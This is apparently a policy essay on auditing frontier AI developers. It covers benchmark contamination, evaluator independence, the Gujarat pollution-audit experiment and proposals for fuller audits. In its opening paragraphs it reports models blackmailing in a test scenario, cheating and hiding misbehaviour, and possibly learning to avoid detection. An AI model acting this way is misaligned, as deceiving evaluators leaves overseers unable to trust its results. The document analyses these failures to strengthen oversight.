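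Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier Claude models treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like AIs in science fiction. A model that did this would be less likely to blackmail anyone in a real office, but it would be unsafe to rely on that.

Evaluation awareness makes very good results harder to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured that the faults were so visible, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A low published rate of misbehaviour could then mean either that the model is safer or that the test no longer works.

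### Gaming and drift

Much of this can happen without anyone meaning to deceive. Developers that collect training data from the web can accidentally pick up test questions posted there. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an October 2024 review of 30 models that found information about overlap between training data and tests for only nine. Developers can evidently avoid most of the problem, since DeepSeek's base model reproduced only 9% of the programming test that Baidu's ERNIE reproduced almost entirely. The difference suggests that Baidu filtered its data less carefully, but it doesn't show that Baidu included the questions deliberately.

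A token limit that was reasonable when testers chose it also understates the abilities of each new model by more, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI has no obvious motive to make models look weak, yet it used a limit of 2.5 million tokens in some of its hacking tests to compare models fairly. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI told readers this limit held down success rates.

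Anthropic deliberately trained its model on scenarios like those in the test, but it did so to stop the behaviour, and it published the finding that results on the broader audit hadn't improved. It would have been gaming the test if it had known about the audit results and advertised only the near-perfect score.

Readers should discount an inflated score by the same amount whether or not anyone intended it. But California's good-faith exception would probably protect only a developer that didn't know its score was inflated. A company that never tests its model on new questions or with a higher token limit can truthfully say it didn't know.

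## Audits and other checks on what developers report

An outside auditor can discover things that a developer would rather not know, for instance by rerunning the developer's tests with new questions or a higher token limit. Audits can also discourage developers from misreporting results they already have. How well they do so depends on how likely the auditor is to find the misreporting, whether the auditor reports it, and what the developer then loses.

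### When honest reporting pays

Let a be the chance that someone audits a developer, d the chance that the audit detects misreporting, F the penalty and G the gain from misreporting. A developer that cares only about money will report honestly when

a × d × F > G

Suppose hiding an alarming result would earn a developer an extra $20 million. Auditors examine one developer in five, and an audit finds a hidden result half the time. The chance of getting caught is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so the penalty must exceed $200 million to make hiding the result unprofitable on average. If a developer that got caught also lost the $20 million, a penalty above $180 million would be enough.

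The maximum fines of $1 million in California and $3 million in New York and Illinois are far below this amount. The European Union's maximum fine exceeds $200 million for a company with turnover above about $6.7 billion, but it applies mostly to hiding results from the regulator.

Auditing every large developer every year, as Illinois will require from 2028, would lower the necessary penalty to $40 million, which is still 40 times California's maximum.

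Customers could impose a much larger penalty than the states do. A developer with $10 billion in yearly sales would lose $200 million if exposure reduced its sales by 2%. But customers can react only to findings that become public, and they may not react strongly to a danger that mostly threatens other people.

The formula also assumes that auditors report what they find. If they do so only with probability h, the condition becomes

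a × d × h × F > G

An auditor who hopes for more work from the same developer has a reason to keep quiet, so h may be well below one.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor each year, who measures their pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while doing the work properly at a typical plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

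*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
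| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of measurements, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements |

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that still chose their own auditors, to see how honest the audits were under the usual rules. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band.

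Across all pollutants, about 44% of readings were over the limit in the repeat measurements, compared with only about 16% in the auditors' reports, so auditors were reporting roughly a third as many violations as there were. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and auditors reported around 86% as many violations as the colleges found. In the earlier example, raising h from 0.35 to 0.86 would cut the necessary penalty from about $570 million to about $230 million.

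Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the experiment.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest punishments mainly for extreme violations. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was only slightly over.

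The four new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. The new rules also didn't get more plants to submit reports, and roughly 30% in both groups filed nothing. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but say these numbers are far from definitive.

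A regulator could apply much of this to AI by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a levy on developers and having a second team rerun some of the tests. If a developer published 30 results and misstated three, a team that picked six at random to rerun would have about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three. If only one result were misstated, the chance would be 20%.

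AI auditors would have a harder job than the engineering colleges, which used a standard method to measure each pollutant. An auditor can rerun a virology test to confirm that a model scores 31% under the developer's conditions, but also has to judge whether those conditions brought out the model's full ability. The developer would also need to keep the exact version of the model it tested.

### Third-party evaluators today

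AI developers still decide when to bring in outside evaluators and on what terms. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, assumes this in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked developers about those terms, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave some of the fullest answers.

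| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (for Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Gives evaluators free use of its models; reports no financial ties to the American and British government institutes or METR | Pays evaluators for their time, whatever they conclude |
| Most access before release | A model without refusal training or filters, with its visible reasoning if the evaluator needs it | A model without the filters relevant to the evaluator's subject |
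| Limits on use | Higher than for ordinary customers, but capped | Higher where needed, but capped |
| Publishing results from before release | Evaluators need OpenAI's approval | DeepMind publishes its own summary and has the final say |

OpenAI didn't include Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio among the evaluators with no financial ties to it. That alone doesn't make their findings unreliable, since skilled evaluators need to be paid. DeepMind's assurance that payment doesn't depend on conclusions is welcome, but evaluators may still worry, as Gujarat's auditors did, that embarrassing the company will lose them the next contract.

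Evaluators also have little time. Two companies in the survey reported that the longest continuous access they had given an evaluator was between two and three weeks. One company said outside tests had finished only after its own staff were already using the model widely. DeepMind made what it called "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and didn't mention them in the model card.

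A developer that must approve publication can block an unwelcome report, although it may seldom do so. METR evaluated an OpenAI model, let the company check the report for confidential material, and said this check hadn't altered its conclusions. Outsiders can't tell whether another evaluator had a different experience. Google DeepMind kept more control in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Its outside testers handed over their data, and the company's experts rated the problems' severity and wrote the reports.

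METR avoids the payment problem by refusing compensation, though it accepts access and free use of models from developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations, 12 of which METR did in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download. METR can test a released proprietary model as a customer would, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. So even without paying METR, a developer that dislikes its conclusions could refuse to work with it again.

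In early 2026 METR got better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could choose which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. This seems a good compromise because a company can protect its secrets without changing METR's conclusions, though readers may not see the best evidence for those conclusions.

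In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this. There is little public evidence so far of what either company has done to keep its promise. METR carried out a second risk assessment from August to October, but it began before the promises, so it isn't clear evidence of progress on them.

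Evaluators embedded in a company could see failed tests and internal incident reports that someone with two weeks of access would miss. But they would work beside the people whose claims they were checking, and might become reluctant to embarrass those colleagues. The arrangement would be much more convincing if evaluators could publish their conclusions without the company's approval and the company couldn't remove an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

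### What developers do with the findings

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for evidence that outside evaluations change what companies do. Their Belfer Center study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company announced a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or access restriction, and linked it to the finding.

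Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings they seemed to ignore. A company has an obvious reason to fix a fault quietly rather than announce that outsiders found it. But customers and regulators can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. If they therefore do nothing in either case, the developer loses little by ignoring the finding, and an audit is a much weaker deterrent.

Governments didn't make up for this. The study found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 findings about possible hazards, and only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes, like those used for food, drugs and transport. For example, a rule might give a developer 60 days to fix a serious fault or explain publicly why it won't, and then have the evaluator retest the model.

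### Proposals for fuller audits

Most of the checks described so far concern particular models or tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose examining the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could interview staff and inspect training records, computing budgets and the inner workings of models.

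Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, depend less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

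A level would help customers because the word "audit" can describe very different amounts of work. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its policy required without checking whether the tests were any good. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework calls for outside security audits, while the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't describe any audits.

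Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, such as when a developer alters its model or loosens a filter after the auditors leave. To protect auditors' independence, they propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, a change that was central to the Gujarat experiment.

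The research behind safety claims also needs checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for such research, with eight principles, a scoring system, four levels of disclosure and seven mechanisms against gaming. The code is meant to make claims easier for outsiders to check, and it doesn't certify any model as safe. In a small pilot, none of ten papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. Only one person judged the papers, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

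In a separate exercise covering eight papers, graders applied Navaie's scoring system fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This consistency is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the code prevents gaming. Navaie recognises that a group could put itself at a disadvantage by adopting the code if others don't, so journals or funders may have to require it.

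### Test questions the developer hasn't seen

Auditors can learn more by rerunning a test with new questions, because a model may have memorised the old ones. Hiding the questions, unlike hiding the scoring criteria, still lets developers know what subject the test covers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen to a market if testers withheld their questions.

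The simulation has six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator and several kinds of investor. In each of 40 rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product improvements, and customers choose a developer partly by its benchmark scores. The decisions of the developers, investors and regulator are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others. The main result is the gap between a model's benchmark score and how satisfied the relevant customers are with it.

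In the runs with language models, withholding questions narrowed this gap on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. The gap could widen because hidden questions sometimes relied on a different mix of skills. If a model's ability at skill i is cᵢ, and the weight of that skill is pᵢ in the public test and hᵢ in the hidden one, its expected score changes by

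Σ cᵢ(hᵢ − pᵢ)

For example, suppose a model scores 0.5 for medical knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. If a public medical test depends 65% on knowledge and 35% on reasoning, the model gets 60.5%. If the hidden version depends 45% on knowledge and 55% on reasoning, it gets 66.5%. The second score is six points higher, but the model is no more useful to doctors.

These results depend heavily on choices Dave and colleagues made, such as which skills each benchmark measures and what customers want. In the runs with fixed rules, starting with a different set of benchmarks stopped the gap from widening for clinical and legal reasoning. When the hidden questions used the same mix of skills as the public ones, there was no stable pattern in either direction. The simulation also doesn't separate the effect of memorised questions from the effects of other differences between public and hidden tests,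 so it can't show how much secrecy prevents memorisation. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of ideas for real studies, not a prediction.

It does suggest the sensible precaution of writing one large set of questions and choosing at random which to publish. Young's experiment is better evidence that new questions are worth writing, though it is not conclusive. One safety filter in that experiment did far worse on new prompts than on published ones.

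### Objections to audits

Thorough audits will cost more than the written tests of a few years ago. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many early evaluations treated models as chatbots. Testing an AI agent that can work for hours takes far more computing and staff time. Full audits have no settled price, but one costing $5 million a year would take less than 1% of the revenue of any company the state laws define as a large developer. A small developer could struggle to pay that much, so it makes sense to begin with the largest companies and check a random sample of their results.

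Leaks are a more serious concern, because somebody could also steal a model's weights from an auditor who has access to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and to security firms that test their defences.

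*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs privacy for both the evaluator and the developer. If a developer records an evaluator's questions, for instance, it could later train a model on them. Google DeepMind says it doesn't record what outside evaluators enter before a model's release, and OpenAI says it can turn off data retention on request where that is technically possible.

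Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests responding by changing how auditors get work and how they are paid, since the same audit firms became more honest under different rules. Such a change would be unusual, because in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor. When the US Congress reformed accounting in 2002, it didn't require companies to rotate their auditors, though three former heads of the financial regulator had recommended it.

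Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless or biased work. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit from more demand for audits, though many of the recommendations would also restrict those organisations.

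A shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Choosing an auditor at random achieves little if only two organisations can do the work and both depend on the same developer. Dividing up the work could help. The forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that producing evidence, for example by trying to break into a company's systems, takes very different skills from judging whether all the evidence supports a conclusion. A good security tester therefore doesn't need to know how to assess a company's whole safety case, or work for an organisation that does.

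Independent researchers could do more of the testing if companies didn't threaten their access or expose them to legal claims. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. The paper proposed a legal safe harbour for researchers acting in good faith. This would be quicker than training a new profession, but these researchers still wouldn't see unreleased models or confidential records.

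*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* raises a more basic objection, that evaluation organisations in practice shift the burden of proof away from developers. It argues that developers should have to prove their models are safe when experts warn of human extinction and disagree about almost everything else. This is a fair criticism of a system in which a developer may release any model that an underfunded evaluator hasn't shown to be dangerous within two weeks. But a law could instead forbid release until the developer has made its own case for safety and an auditor has confirmed the evidence. An unfinished audit would then delay the release.
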